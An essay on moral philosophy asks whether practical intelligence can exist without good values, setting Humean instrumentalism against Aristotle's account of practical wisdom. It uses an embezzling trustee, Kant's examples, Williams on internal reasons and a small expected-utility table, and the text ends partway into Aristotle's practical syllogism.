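# Whether practical intelligence and good values can be separated: Humean and Aristotelian accounts of practical reason

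## What it would mean to separate intelligence from values

Practical reason is the capacity to work out what to do and to act on the result. Practical intelligence is skill in using that capacity, which a brilliant mathematician may lack. People differ in this skill and in what they value, and moral philosophers have long disagreed about how far these differences are independent. On the Humean account, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), desires supply a person's ends and reason only informs and serves them, so someone can reason faultlessly and have any values at all. On the Aristotelian account, which goes back to Aristotle in the fourth century BC, excellence in practical reason includes a correct grasp of which ends are good, which requires a good character.

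### A trustee who steals

Suppose a trustee skillfully manages the savings of several dozen retired people. He forecasts when each client will need cash, diversifies their investments sensibly, stays calm when markets fall and prepares for audits months in advance. He also sees that he could take a large part of the money for himself. The clients hardly read their statements, the auditor checks only what he hands over, and he has devised a series of false fees that would leave almost no trace. He wants to retire early to a house by the sea. He knows that some of his clients would end their lives poor and that nearly everyone would call it theft. He doesn't care about either, and he takes the money without being caught.

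Nobody in the dispute denies that the embezzler acts wrongly. The question is whether his practical reasoning is also bad, and the story leaves out the easy grounds for saying that it is. He has not misjudged the risk, he is not in a panic or a rage, he understands the harm, and he will not regret it later. A real embezzler may well fail on one of these counts, and a critic could then fault his reasoning without mentioning his values.

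A second trustee has the same training and talents as he does. She has never taken anything from a client or seriously thought of doing so.

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant described a man much like the thief. Someone recommends a steward to you as a prudent man who never misses a chance to advance his own interest. The steward also has good taste, and spends money on learning, instructive company and even the needy. But he will use other people's money for these purposes as if it were his own, if he is sure he will not be caught. Kant says you would think the recommender was either mocking you or out of his mind.

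The steward's ends are rather attractive, which shows that a person with bad values need not want anything monstrous. A house by the sea is an ordinary thing to want. Both men lack any concern for the fact that the money belongs to somebody else. Kant took the reaction to the steward as evidence that even the most ordinary observer can tell morality from self-love, and it is fair evidence for that. It does not settle whether the steward has made a mistake in his thinking, since one can refuse to hire a man without supposing him to be confused. Kant's example of a card player who cheats and wins raises the same question. The player can call himself prudent because he is richer, and worthless because he cheated, and Kant infers that the two verdicts rest on different standards. Humeans dispute that the second is a standard of *reason*.

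### The terms of the dispute

Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, define practical reason as the general human capacity for resolving, through reflection, what one is to do. It is practical both because it is about action and because it leads to action. The trustee uses theoretical reason when he asks whether interest rates will rise next year, and if all goes well he forms a belief. He uses practical reason when he asks whether to sell the bonds, and he forms an intention.

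A belief represents how things are and ought to give way when they turn out otherwise. If the trustee believes that a client's account will last the year and the figures show that it won't, he should drop the belief. A desire works the other way round. When he discovers that he doesn't own the house he wants, he keeps wanting it and tries to get it. Wallace and Kiesewetter draw this contrast for intentions, which they compare to an architect's blueprints rather than sketches of an existing building. Much of the Humean account is based on the contrast, since it is not obvious how a state that doesn't represent how things are could be mistaken about them.

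An *end* is what an agent aims at, and a *means* is what the agent does to bring it about. One thing can be both. The stolen money is the thief's end in charging false fees and his means to the house. The chain stops at something he wants for its own sake, perhaps a life of leisure, and this is a *final end*. When philosophers ask whether intelligence and values can be separated, by "values" they mostly mean an agent's final ends and how much weight the agent gives each. Both trustees look after their clients with care, but the honest one counts her clients' security among her final ends, while for the thief it is a means of keeping his position until he is ready to steal.

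*Instrumental rationality* is taking effective means to one's ends, whatever they are. The thief has a great deal of it. He would have less if he longed for the house but never did anything to get it. Wallace and Kiesewetter report that many philosophers have found this the least controversial norm of practical reason, but applying it to any end whatever raises a difficulty. Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental* that the means to a person's end may be wicked or crazy, and then the person ought not to take them. So the fact that false fees are the trustee's best route to the house does not by itself show that he ought to file them.

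An agent is *coherent* when its beliefs, preferences and intentions do not conflict. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. He could consistently hold any two of these beliefs, but not all three. Intentions can conflict with beliefs in a similar way. The thief would be incoherent if he intended to retire in the spring, believed that he could do so only by filing the false fees tonight, and did not intend to file them.

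Another failure of this kind is *incontinence* (*akrasia* in Greek), which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the example of a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that it is time to get back to a conference paper. A trustee who took the money while convinced that he should leave it alone would be incontinent. The trustee in the story is not, because he has decided that stealing is the thing to do and he does it.

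Coherence is one standard for judging an attitude, and there may be others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, Brunero and Kolodny distinguish whether an attitude fits with the agent's other attitudes from whether the agent ought to have it, or has reason to. The thief's intention to steal fits very well with his other attitudes, but that doesn't settle whether he ought to have it, or has reason to.

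A *virtue of character*, such as courage or justice, is a trained disposition to feel, want and choose well. Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people who do what is just unwillingly, or for some ulterior reason, are not yet just, because a just person chooses such acts for their own sake. A trustee who doesn't steal only because he fears the auditor acts as a just person would, but lacks the virtue. One sign that a trustee has the virtue is that she isn't tempted to steal.

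### Three questions in one

The question of whether intelligence and good values can be separated combines at least three questions, and people who seem to disagree may be answering different ones.

The first question, the *existence question*, is whether an agent with great practical ability and no good values could exist. The trustee is a weak test of this, because he may be devoted to his sister and his gifts may not reach beyond money. A full test would take away whatever good values he has left and extend his ability to everything a person must manage, including friendships, a reputation and the course of a whole life. It is less clear what we would then be imagining. Such an agent might also be conceivable even if human psychology does not allow one, and evidence about actual people bears mainly on what human psychology allows.

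The *error question* is whether such an agent must be making some mistake of reason, as opposed to whether such agents often do. Nearly everyone agrees that it is a mistake to hold a false belief about the facts, to choose means badly, or to have attitudes that conflict with one another. The trustee in the story makes none of these mistakes, but whether he makes some other kind is disputed. Perhaps he errs in pursuing a life of leisure by stealing from his clients, because such a life is not worth having. Or perhaps his clients' claim to their savings is a reason for him to leave the money alone whatever he happens to want, and he has failed to respond to it. If there are no further kinds of mistake like these, then we can call the trustee dishonest, callous and dangerous, but not irrational. This matters greatly for moral philosophy because, as Way puts it, if instrumental rationality is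 the whole of practical rationality, then it is not always rational to be moral.

The *skill question* is whether the thief's ability is the same one that a good and wise person has. In the *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant compares a physician's precepts for making a patient healthy with a poisoner's precepts for ensuring death, and finds them of equal value in that each serves its purpose perfectly. He adds that parents have their children taught all sorts of skills, because nobody knows what ends the children will later have, but commonly neglect to train the children's judgment about which ends are worth choosing. This complaint makes sense only if children can be trained in skills without being trained in judgment.

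The comparison suggests that the two trustees have the same ability to plan and use it for different ends. If the thief had a change of heart, he would have nothing new to learn. On another view, the honest trustee notices things as she plans because she cares about her clients, for instance that a man who has just lost his wife agrees to every proposal without taking it in. The thief notices such things when they are useful to him. On this view, a reformed thief would have a good deal to learn, and his earlier ability was a different and lesser one that happened to produce similar accounts.

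The answers to the three questions are partly independent, as Aristotle's view illustrates. He grants that a clever bad man will by calculation get what he aims at, though what he gets is a great evil. But he also holds that nobody can be practically wise without being good. The existence of capable villains is therefore no objection to his view. Someone might also think that the thief lacks an ability the honest trustee has, but deny that the thief is making a mistake, just as a pianist's inability to improvise does not mean that she plays wrong notes.

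This independence is limited, because the answer to the existence question depends on what "great practical ability" means. If it includes knowing which ends are good, then by definition no agent has it without good values. If it means only the ability to achieve one's ends, an agent could very probably have it without good values, and the error and skill questions are then the more interesting ones.

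### How the accounts answer

A Humean says yes to the existence question, because being good at finding means doesn't determine what the means are for. On the error question, Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, allows us to call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a false supposition or the agent chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Modern Humeans usually also assess the agent's ends together. They can criticise a desire for leisure if satisfying it would wreck something the agent cares about more, such as professional success. The trustee passes all these tests, so on this view he makes no mistake. On the skill question, he has the same ability as the honest trustee but uses it to serve other desires. These are the modern theory's answers, and Wallace and Kiesewetter mention that Hume himself may have been sceptical about every form of practical reason,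 including the instrumental one.

An Aristotelian also says that such an agent can exist, as long as the ability is only cleverness, Aristotle's term for the power to achieve whatever aim one has. The Aristotelian answers yes to the error question, because action starts from a view of what is best, and wickedness, Aristotle writes, deceives us about that starting point. The thief's planning therefore starts from a mistake. The Aristotelian answers no to the skill question, because practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing, and the thief has only cleverness.

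Kantians hold a third view, that reason alone can condemn some ends, and some ways of pursuing them, whatever the agent desires, and that a person needs no trained character to see this. Kant's own example also resembles the trustee's case. A man whose principle is to increase his fortune by every safe means holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. He asks whether everyone could act on the principle of denying a deposit that nobody can prove, and sees at once that the principle would destroy itself as a law, because there would then be no deposits. Kant thinks the most ordinary understanding can manage this without instruction, whereas working out what will bring lasting advantage takes knowledge of the world. He agrees with the other two accounts on the existence question, writing that intelligence, wit and judgement can become extremely bad if the will that uses them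 is not good. He agrees with the Aristotelians on the error question, because he thinks the thief acts on a principle that reason rules out. His example of the physician and the poisoner puts him closer to the Humeans on skill, at least where skill means finding the way to an end.

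## The Humean account: desire sets the ends and reason finds the means

The classic argument for separating reason from ends is in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume was arguing against philosophers who thought that reason alone tells us right from wrong. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, identifies two of them. Samuel Clarke held that reason apprehends unchanging moral facts, so denying an obligation is as bad as asserting an obvious contradiction. William Wollaston held that actions assert things and that a wrong action asserts a falsehood. On his view, an embezzler in effect declares that his clients' money is his own. If either man was right, the embezzler makes a fairly obvious mistake of reason.

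### Hume's argument

Hume argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. "Passion" is his word for desires, aversions and emotions of every kind, including calm ones. He holds that reason discovers truth and falsehood, either by demonstration or by inferring causes and effects from experience.

Demonstration traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. Hume thinks hardly anyone will claim that a proof by itself makes people act. A merchant adds up his accounts with somebody because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Without some such purpose, the total would not interest him. Arithmetic therefore affects what we do only by helping us judge causes and effects.

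Causal reasoning looks more promising, since it plainly changes what people do. According to Hume, when we expect pleasure or pain from an object, we feel drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling then spreads to whatever we find to be its causes or effects. The embezzler wants the house by the sea. He works out that false fees would pay for it, and now he wants to file false fees, which nobody would want to do for its own sake. If he had worked out that the auditor would notice, he would have wanted to do something else. His reasoning directs the impulse, but the impulse comes from the prospect of the house. If he cared about neither the house nor the fees, learning that one leads to the other would not move him to act.

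Hume infers that reason cannot stop us from acting either. Only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and if reason could supply one, it could also produce action by itself, which he has just denied. Here he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

This inference is sound if reason can't move us, but Hume's case for that is weaker than it looks. He lists two kinds of reasoning and argues that neither moves us on its own. Someone who believes in practical reasoning will reply that he has left out a third kind, which ends in an intention. Millgram (1995) makes this complaint in *Was Hume a Humean?* and calls the two-part list a terrible premise, because anyone who needed persuading of the conclusion would be very unlikely to accept the list.

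Hume also argues that a passion cannot contradict truth or reason, because it is not a copy of anything. Only a copy can contradict them, by failing to match its original, as a false idea does. When he is angry, he says, he is no more referring to some other object than when he is thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall.

The comparison with height is hard to accept. If the clients found out, they would be angry with the trustee about their savings, whereas height isn't directed at anyone or about anything. Modern Humeans mostly concede that a desire has an object, and claim only that a desire, unlike a belief, isn't mistaken when the world fails to match it. That is enough for their purposes if no desire is also a way of getting something right. But Millgram asks why a mental state could not both respond to the world and guide action, as emotions seem to. For example, a client who grows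 afraid on reading her statement may have noticed a real problem with her savings.

This is why Hume calls a passion unreasonable only when it is accompanied by a false belief or a bad choice of means. The embezzler's desire involved neither, so it was not unreasonable by this test. Hume adds that even when a passion fails the test, it is strictly the judgment that is unreasonable. In his example, someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and the longing stops once he is convinced that it isn't, without any struggle between reason and desire.

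Hume holds that a preference is not contrary to reason if it involves no false judgment, and he gives three examples. A man doesn't go against reason, he says, if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, if he accepts his own ruin to save a stranger from slight discomfort, or if he knowingly prefers a smaller good for himself to a larger one. People usually quote only the first example, which makes Hume sound like an advocate of selfishness, but the second is just as extreme in its selflessness and the third is about imprudence. An embezzler who knew that he would be happier honest, and stole anyway, would not be acting against reason in Hume's sense. Modern Humeans who assess an agent's ends together are stricter about such cases.

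### Calm passions

An obvious objection is that people feel conflict between reason and desire. Someone who is tempted at midnight to take the money, but decides against it in the morning, will probably say that reason won.

On Hume's account, she has mistaken a calm passion for reason. Some passions are violent, like the fear of immediate danger, but others are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples of calm passions include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general attraction to good and aversion to evil. Reasoning usually involves little feeling too, so people who judge by feeling mistake calm passions for reasoning. Hume gives more everyday examples in a later dissertation on the passions. When we say that a man is diligent in his profession "from reason", we mean that he has a calm desire for riches. When we say that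 another man is just "from reason", we mean that he has a calm regard for the public good or for his character.

Calm passions need not be weak. For Hume, strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, and he thinks nobody has it all the time. The same passion can also be calm on one occasion and violent on another. Resentment, for example, may stay calm for years and then turn violent after a fresh injury.

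This accounts rather well for the embezzler. He seems reasonable because he is patient and gives up small pleasures for a distant one. On Hume's view, these are signs that a calm desire for a comfortable life governs him, and the honest trustee's steadiness is a sign that other calm desires govern her. But this explanation of how we mistake a calm passion for reason relies on the earlier arguments that reason never moves us. A rationalist can still say that in the morning the tempted trustee simply saw that she ought not to steal.

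### Whether Hume was a Humean

Philosophers today mostly use "Humean" for the view, also called instrumentalism, that practical reasoning consists only of working out the means to one's ends. They disagree about whether Hume held this view, because he may not have counted even this as practical reasoning.

Millgram uses an example to distinguish Hume's view from instrumentalism. Someone wants a persimmon and concludes that he can have one by taking it from the top of the refrigerator. He has no conflicting desire, yet he doesn't come to want to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call him irrational, but on Millgram's reading Hume would not. On this reading, people usually come to want what they discover will get them what they already want, but this is only a fact about human psychology, and someone who didn't would be making no mistake.

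The evidence for this reading is mainly the form of Hume's arguments. Millgram points out that, if valid, they show that no reasoning, including reasoning about means, can produce or oppose a passion. He also finds that Hume's image of reason as the slave of the passions fits instrumentalism badly. Instrumentalists hold that when reasoning identifies the means to something we desire, we are irrational unless we come to desire the means too. Reason would then be giving orders to the passions, which is not a slave's role.

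Millgram traces this odd view to Hume's theory of how thoughts get their content. In the *Treatise*, ideas are something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them. Every visible feature of a picture belongs to what it depicts, so if you wrote "belief" across a mental picture of a landscape, you would get a picture of a landscape with writing in the sky. Only the picture's brightness, which Hume calls vivacity, can distinguish believing in a golden mountain from imagining one. But added brightness does not turn a fancy into a desire, or a desire into a belief. Hume therefore has to say that desires are not pictures of anything, which leaves them with no content for reasoning to work on. Millgram infers that modern Humeans cannot borrow Hume's arguments, because nobody now accepts the theory of content behind them. In an appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume withdrew the claim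 that ideas of the same object differ only in vivacity, and Millgram finds a more instrumentalist argument in Hume's later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He regards this as strong circumstantial evidence for his reading.

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, also reads Hume as a sceptic about practical reason, but on different grounds, which Mason sets out. Korsgaard holds that a rational agent acts because the agent sees that reason requires the action. On her reading, Hume recognises only causal necessity, so he can say that our desires cause us to take the means, but not that reason requires it. She adds that an instrumentalist must be able to call people irrational if they fail to take the means to their acknowledged ends even though they have not miscalculated, and that Hume never describes such people. Korsgaard also attacks instrumentalism itself, arguing that a requirement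 to take the means is empty without some standard for ends.

Radcliffe (1997) defends the traditional reading in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*. She agrees that for Hume reason alone produces no action, but thinks that reason and sentiment together can reach conclusions that guide action. In her example, which Mason reports, a woman feels displeasure at cruelty and so comes to believe that she ought to avoid it. She sees that talking about her own success in front of a certain friend would be cruel, and concludes that she ought not to do it. If she boasts anyway, she has failed in virtue but not in rationality. Korsgaard would say that in that case the woman wasn't engaged in practical reasoning, and Radcliffe replies that this assumes the Kantian view instead of arguing for it.

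Much of this disagreement is about what to call practical reasoning. If reasoning is practical whenever it helps to bring about an action, Hume certainly believes in it. Millgram objects that this use of the word is too loose, because any reasoning can affect what we do. If reasoning is practical only when a person would be irrational not to follow it, Hume probably doesn't believe in it, at least in the *Treatise*. On either reading the embezzler isn't irrational, since he takes effective means to his end and a sceptic doesn't think reason requires even that.

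*Humean Rationality* (Tasset 2025, *Iberian Journal of the History of Economic Thought*) offers a third reading that could threaten that verdict, arguing that Hume has norms for ends as well as for means. John Rawls's lectures treat Hume's account of deliberation as psychology, but Tasset uses Rawls's own exposition to argue against this. According to Rawls, Hume's deliberators make vague desires specific, schedule competing desires, and weigh conflicting final ends. Tasset argues that information about means alone could not settle a conflict between freedom and security. He gives even more importance to Hume's "judicious spectator". Our sympathy is stronger for people near us, but when we judge someone's character we correct for this by taking up a general point of view that leaves out our own interests. Rawls allowed that some of these passages might become a conception of practical reasoning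 "if pressed".

Tasset shows that Hume had standards for judging ends, but it is less clear that they are standards of reason. Tasset himself says that a feeling of humanity lets us take up the general point of view, and that for Hume deliberation alone can neither awaken nor remove a passion. An embezzler who lacks the feeling of humanity would displease the judicious spectator without having reasoned badly. *Hume and practical reason*, which also opposes the sceptical reading, counts the social practice of describing and evaluating people's characters as practical reason, and so avoids the difficulty. The embezzler might well fall short in practical reason under this broad definition, but a Humean could accept that without granting that the embezzler had made an error.

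Hume would still have condemned the embezzler, because he had his own theory of virtue. Millican, in *Hume*, describes it as a virtue ethics with a utilitarian standard. On this theory, we judge actions as signs of character, and we count a trait as a virtue if it is useful or agreeable to the person who has it or to others. Hume uses this standard to remove celibacy, fasting and humility from the list of virtues. He gives reason a large share in moral judgment, because finding out which traits are useful often takes much reasoning. He also calls people who deny the reality of moral distinctions disingenuous. In a passage that Radcliffe quotes, he esteems a man for the dexterity in business that got him out of great difficulties. So by Hume's standard the embezzler's skill would be a merit, but his dishonesty would be a vice. Hume admits that a "sensible knave" who cheats when it is safe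 may be beyond persuasion, but he doesn't conclude that this makes the knave's character any better. Mason warns modern Humeans against adopting Hume's views about reasons without his views about character.

### A thesis about motivation and a thesis about reasons

The modern Humean account, which does not depend on what Hume thought, combines two theses that are easy to confuse. The first, about motivation, is that nobody acts intentionally without a desire, so a belief alone is never enough. The second, about reasons, is that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve something she wants.

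The word "reason" makes it easy to confuse the thesis about motivation with the thesis about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes a motivating reason, which answers the question of why someone did something, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of doing it. The embezzler's motivating reason was that he wanted the house and believed that false fees would pay for it. A philosopher can accept that every action has an explanation of this kind and still say that the clients' need was a normative reason not to steal, whatever the embezzler wanted. She then accepts the thesis about motivation but rejects the thesis about reasons. The opposite combination is less common but also consistent. A philosopher can hold that a belief sometimes moves a person by itself, but that what a person has reason to do always depends on her desires.

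Michael Smith has defended the thesis about motivation by appealing to the different ways beliefs and desires fit the world. But only the thesis about reasons implies that the embezzler, who wanted nothing that honesty would serve, had no reason to be honest. Mason reports that Thomas Nagel drew this consequence from Hume's view. On that view, the justification of morality ultimately rests on the emotion of sympathy, so a person who lacked sympathy would have no reason to be moral.

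Ordinary cases make the thesis about reasons plausible. Mason gives the example of a knitter who wants to finish a scarf quickly and so has a reason to choose a thick yarn, while someone making a blanket for a friend's baby has a reason to choose a finer cotton. Beliefs seem different, since two people with the same evidence don't have reason to believe different things because one of them is in a hurry. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallace and Kiesewetter discuss a similar case, in which one person likes to dance and another detests it, and they raise two doubts about what it proves. First, the desire may not be what ultimately explains the reason. Perhaps the dancer's reason is that she will enjoy herself, and her desire is a response to that. Second, even if desires explain some of our reasons, that doesn't show that they explain all of them.

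### Williams on internal reasons

The most influential modern argument for the thesis about reasons is in Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). Williams starts from a crude version that he calls sub-Humean, since Hume's own view was more complex: a person has a reason to do something if and only if it will serve some desire of his. He then revises it to deal with false beliefs. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. We can explain why he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, and he acts rationally given his belief. But it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink it. So Williams excludes desires that depend on false beliefs, and false beliefs about what will satisfy a desire. It follows that people can be wrong about their own reasons and can have reasons that they don't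 know of.

Williams also defines desire broadly. An agent's *subjective motivational set* includes ways of evaluating things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects, and these need not be selfish. His view of deliberation is broad too. Besides working out what would cause the result we want, we may look for the most convenient or pleasant way to get it, arrange several aims in order, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to us. Someone who wants an entertaining evening still has to work out what would be entertaining. Picturing a plan more concretely can also make a person lose his desire for it or find a new one. Philosophers usually state the resulting condition in Williams's later words: a person has a reason to do something only if there is a *sound deliberative route* to it from his motivational set.

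This complicates the embezzler's case. Suppose he has never pictured what the theft would mean for any of his clients. Then one of them, a widow, explains how she will pay for heating. He thinks of his sister, whom he loves, and no longer wants the money. If a sound deliberative route led from his affection for his sister to leaving the money alone, he had a reason to leave it alone all along. Under Williams's condition, he lacks that reason only if no amount of accurate thought and imagination, starting from anything he cares about, would lead him to leave the money alone.

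Some people would say that he has a reason even then. Williams calls this an *external* reason and illustrates it with Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's family insists that he join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. He hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, but his family would still say that he has a reason to.

Williams argues against the family that if something is a reason for action, then someone could act for that reason, and it would help explain what he did. The family tradition cannot explain anything Owen does while he is indifferent to it, but it could if he came to believe that it was a reason for him. A defender of external reasons needs Owen to come round by thinking correctly, not merely because stirring speeches moved him. So the belief must be roughly that anyone who deliberated rationally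 would end up with this motivation, whatever he had wanted before. Williams replies that deliberation has to start from some existing motivation. If one of Owen's motivations led rationally to the army, his reason would be internal, and if none does, Williams sees no way for him to get there by reasoning.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. We can still call a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and often should. But calling the person irrational when nothing in their motivational set supports the charge is "bluff". The trouble with the egoistic person, he writes, "is not characteristically irrationality".

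Whether Williams's condition establishes the Humean view depends on what sound deliberation includes. A Kantian can accept the condition and claim that sound deliberation leads every rational agent to accept moral constraints. Williams replies, in a passage Mason quotes, that these constraints would then belong to everybody's motivational set, but that someone has to argue for this. So his condition doesn't establish the Humean view without a further reason to think the Kantian argument fails. Other opponents deny that deliberation must start from an existing motivation. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter, these opponents argue that we form beliefs by responding to reasons for believing, so perhaps we can form intentions by responding to reasons for acting. Williams puts the burden of proof on these opponents but doesn't show that they could never meet it.

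Williams also welcomes some vagueness in the idea of a deliberative route. He sees no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces this partly to his view that imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation. The vagueness is true to life, but it makes the thesis harder to test, since one reader will say that the embezzler reasoned his way out of the theft in the widow's kitchen and another that he simply changed. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers whether the doctrine might fail on its own terms because it relies on a rationally sound route. "Sound" is a term of praise, so it implies a standard. If that standard doesn't come from the agent's own motivations, his reasons depend on something besides what he wants.

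### The trustee's choice in numbers

Decision theory is the most exact form of the idea that a rational agent's attitudes must cohere. An agent assigns each possible outcome a probability and a *utility*, which measures how strongly she prefers it. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. On the usual view, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

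Suppose that the two trustees face the same choice, and that the following invented figures measure how well each party would fare.

| | Trustee | Clients together |
|---|---|---|
| Honest management | 10 | 100 |
| Embezzling, undetected (probability 0.9) | 60 | −100 |
| Embezzling, caught (probability 0.1) | −50 | 0 |

The thief counts only his own welfare. Honest management is worth 10 to him. Embezzling is worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−50) = 49, so he steals. The honest trustee counts her clients' welfare equally with her own. For her, honest management is worth 10 + 100 = 110. Embezzling is worth 0.9 × (60 − 100) + 0.1 × (−50 + 0) = −41, so she doesn't steal.

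The two trustees agree about the chance of detection and about what the clients stand to lose, and neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic. Showing the thief the clients' column again would not change his mind, since he has read it and gives it no weight. Let *w* be the weight that a trustee gives to the clients' welfare compared with his own. Honest management is then worth 10 + 100*w* to him and embezzling 49 − 90*w*, so he will be honest if *w* is greater than 39/190, or about 0.21. Even a rather selfish man would leave the money alone if he cared about his clients a quarter as much as about himself. Information can also make the thief honest, but only by changing his estimate of his own prospects. If he learned that the chance of being caught was above 5/11, or about 45 per cent, honesty would be better for him even with *w* at zero.

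Could the rules of coherence tell the trustee what *w* should be? The standard axioms require an agent's preferences to be *complete*, so that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Her preferences must also be *transitive*, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. *Independence* requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and some third option to the same gamble with B in place of A. A trustee who preferred the house to his good name, his good name to a pension, and the pension to the house would violate transitivity. No set of utilities could represent his preferences, and a dealer could charge him a little for each exchange until he had what he started with and less money.

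Neither of our trustees does anything like this. The axioms concern how preferences fit together, not what is preferred, so they permit any value of *w*, even a negative one. A trustee who hated his clients, with *w* at −1, would value embezzling at 139 and honest management at −90, and would be as coherent as the other two.

Philosophers have questioned whether rational people must maximise expected utility. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention people who settle for what is good enough, who stick to earlier plans without recalculating, or who care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than the theory allows. They also point out that if we infer an agent's preferences only from her behaviour, we can interpret almost any choice as maximising, so the theory is no longer a standard that anyone could fail to meet. These are serious difficulties for decision theory, but solving them would not determine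 the value of *w*.

Some defenders of the theory therefore correct an agent's desires before applying it, commonly by counting only those she would keep if she knew the relevant facts and deliberated calmly. But the thief is already well informed and calm, so his desires survive this correction. We could exclude them by adding that objectionable desires don't count, but Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that this abandons the Humean framework, because it judges ends by a standard independent of what the agent is disposed to want.

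### What attracts people to the account

Mason quotes the Humean philosopher Donald Hubin, who calls Humeanism "the theory to beat". It is appealing because it explains a person's action simply, by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The same explanation works for other animals since, as Hume argued, they adapt means to ends much as we do. Humeans can say that people differ from other animals in how much they know, how far ahead they plan and how many things they want, without adding a special power to detect what is worth wanting.

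The account also needs no special moral facts. A Humean can build the whole theory of practical reason from what people want and what causes what, both of which science can study. Someone who thinks the embezzler had a reason to be honest whatever he wanted has to say what kind of fact this is and how we find out about it. However, the Humean's advantage is smaller than it seems if she also holds that everyone ought to take the means to their ends, since that norm also applies to people whether or not they want to comply with it. She could avoid the problem by becoming a sceptic about practical reason, as Hume perhaps was, but then she could not criticise the man who leaves his persimmon on the refrigerator.

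Finally, the account fits how easily we imagine skilled villains. We can read a novel about a patient, observant and well-organised swindler without finding the character contradictory or expecting his reasoning to prove flawed. This is good evidence that our ordinary idea of skill in planning does not include decency. It is weaker evidence about practical intelligence as a whole, because such novels mostly show the swindler at work on his fraud, and rarely maintaining a long friendship or raising a child.

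## Aristotle's account: no practical wisdom without virtue

By Hume's standard, the embezzler has a useful skill and a bad character, and neither judgment affects the other. Aristotle agrees that the man has a skill but denies that it is practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the excellence of deliberating well about how to live. He argues in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12–13 that nobody can be practically wise without being good, or good in the full sense without being practically wise.

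### What practical wisdom is for

Aristotle begins by asking why anyone needs practical wisdom, which is knowledge of what is just, good and *fine* (*kalon*, meaning noble or admirable). Good people already do just and fine things, and they seem not to need knowledge of justice to do them, just as healthy people look and move like healthy people without knowing any medicine. People who want to become good don't seem to need practical wisdom either, because they could take advice from someone who has it. A trustee who wanted to do right by her clients could ask a wise friend, as we consult a doctor when we are ill instead of studying medicine.

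Aristotle replies that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of a part of the soul. He then says that we need both virtue of character and practical wisdom to live as human beings should, because "virtue makes us aim at the right target" and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. Scholars often quote the claim about virtue as "virtue makes the goal right".

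This doesn't yet solve the puzzle, since the wise friend could also tell the trustee what leads to the target. So Aristotle goes back to the difference between doing what is just and being just. Being just requires choosing the act for its own sake. He says that virtue makes the decision right, but carrying it out takes another capacity.

Two comparisons in Piñeros Glasscock's *Reason in Action in Aristotle* show what this distinction has to achieve. A novice copies a good golfer, gets everything wrong, and hits a hole in one by luck. It counts as much as the good golfer's would. Someone in a bar imitates a Spanish speaker at the next table and gets every sound right, but she still isn't speaking Spanish, because the sounds don't express any knowledge of the language. If acting justly is like golf, the trustee only needs to call her friend and follow the instructions. Aristotle has to show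 that it is like speaking a language, so that she could follow all of those instructions and still not be acting justly in the full sense.

### Cleverness and villainy

The other capacity Aristotle mentions is cleverness (*deinotes*), which deserves praise if its target is fine but is villainy (*panourgia*) if the target is bad. Another translation of *Book 6* has "the power of the villain". Piñeros Glasscock points out that the Greek word was unflattering in Aristotle's time, and people commonly used it for those who got their way by deceit. In a speech by the orator Antiphon, the speaker asks his hearers to attribute anything he expresses well to truthfulness and not to cleverness. Aristotle drops this suggestion of deceit and treats cleverness itself as neutral.

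Aristotle thereby concedes a good deal to the Humean. He would call the embezzler clever, and he would say that the honest trustee also needs cleverness to be wise, because a kindly trustee who could never work out how to protect her clients' savings would lack wisdom.

So even for Aristotle the two trustees have something in common, though it isn't obvious how much. The wise person may have the same power as the villain and use it for a better end, or the power itself may change when it becomes wisdom. Aristotle's wording slightly favours a change. He calls the power an "eye of the soul" that doesn't reach its proper condition without virtue, which suggests that the villain's eye is defective and not merely pointing the wrong way. However, the only thing he says the villain fails to see is the right end. If that is all the villain misses, the power is the same in both, and the honest trustee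 is no better than the thief at finding and using means.

### A starting point that only good people see

Aristotle's argument that the villain isn't wise depends on the structure of practical reasoning, which he describes as a syllogism. Philosophers call it the *practical syllogism*. It starts with a premise about the end, which says that what is best is such and such. Further premises describe the situation, and the conclusion is what to do.

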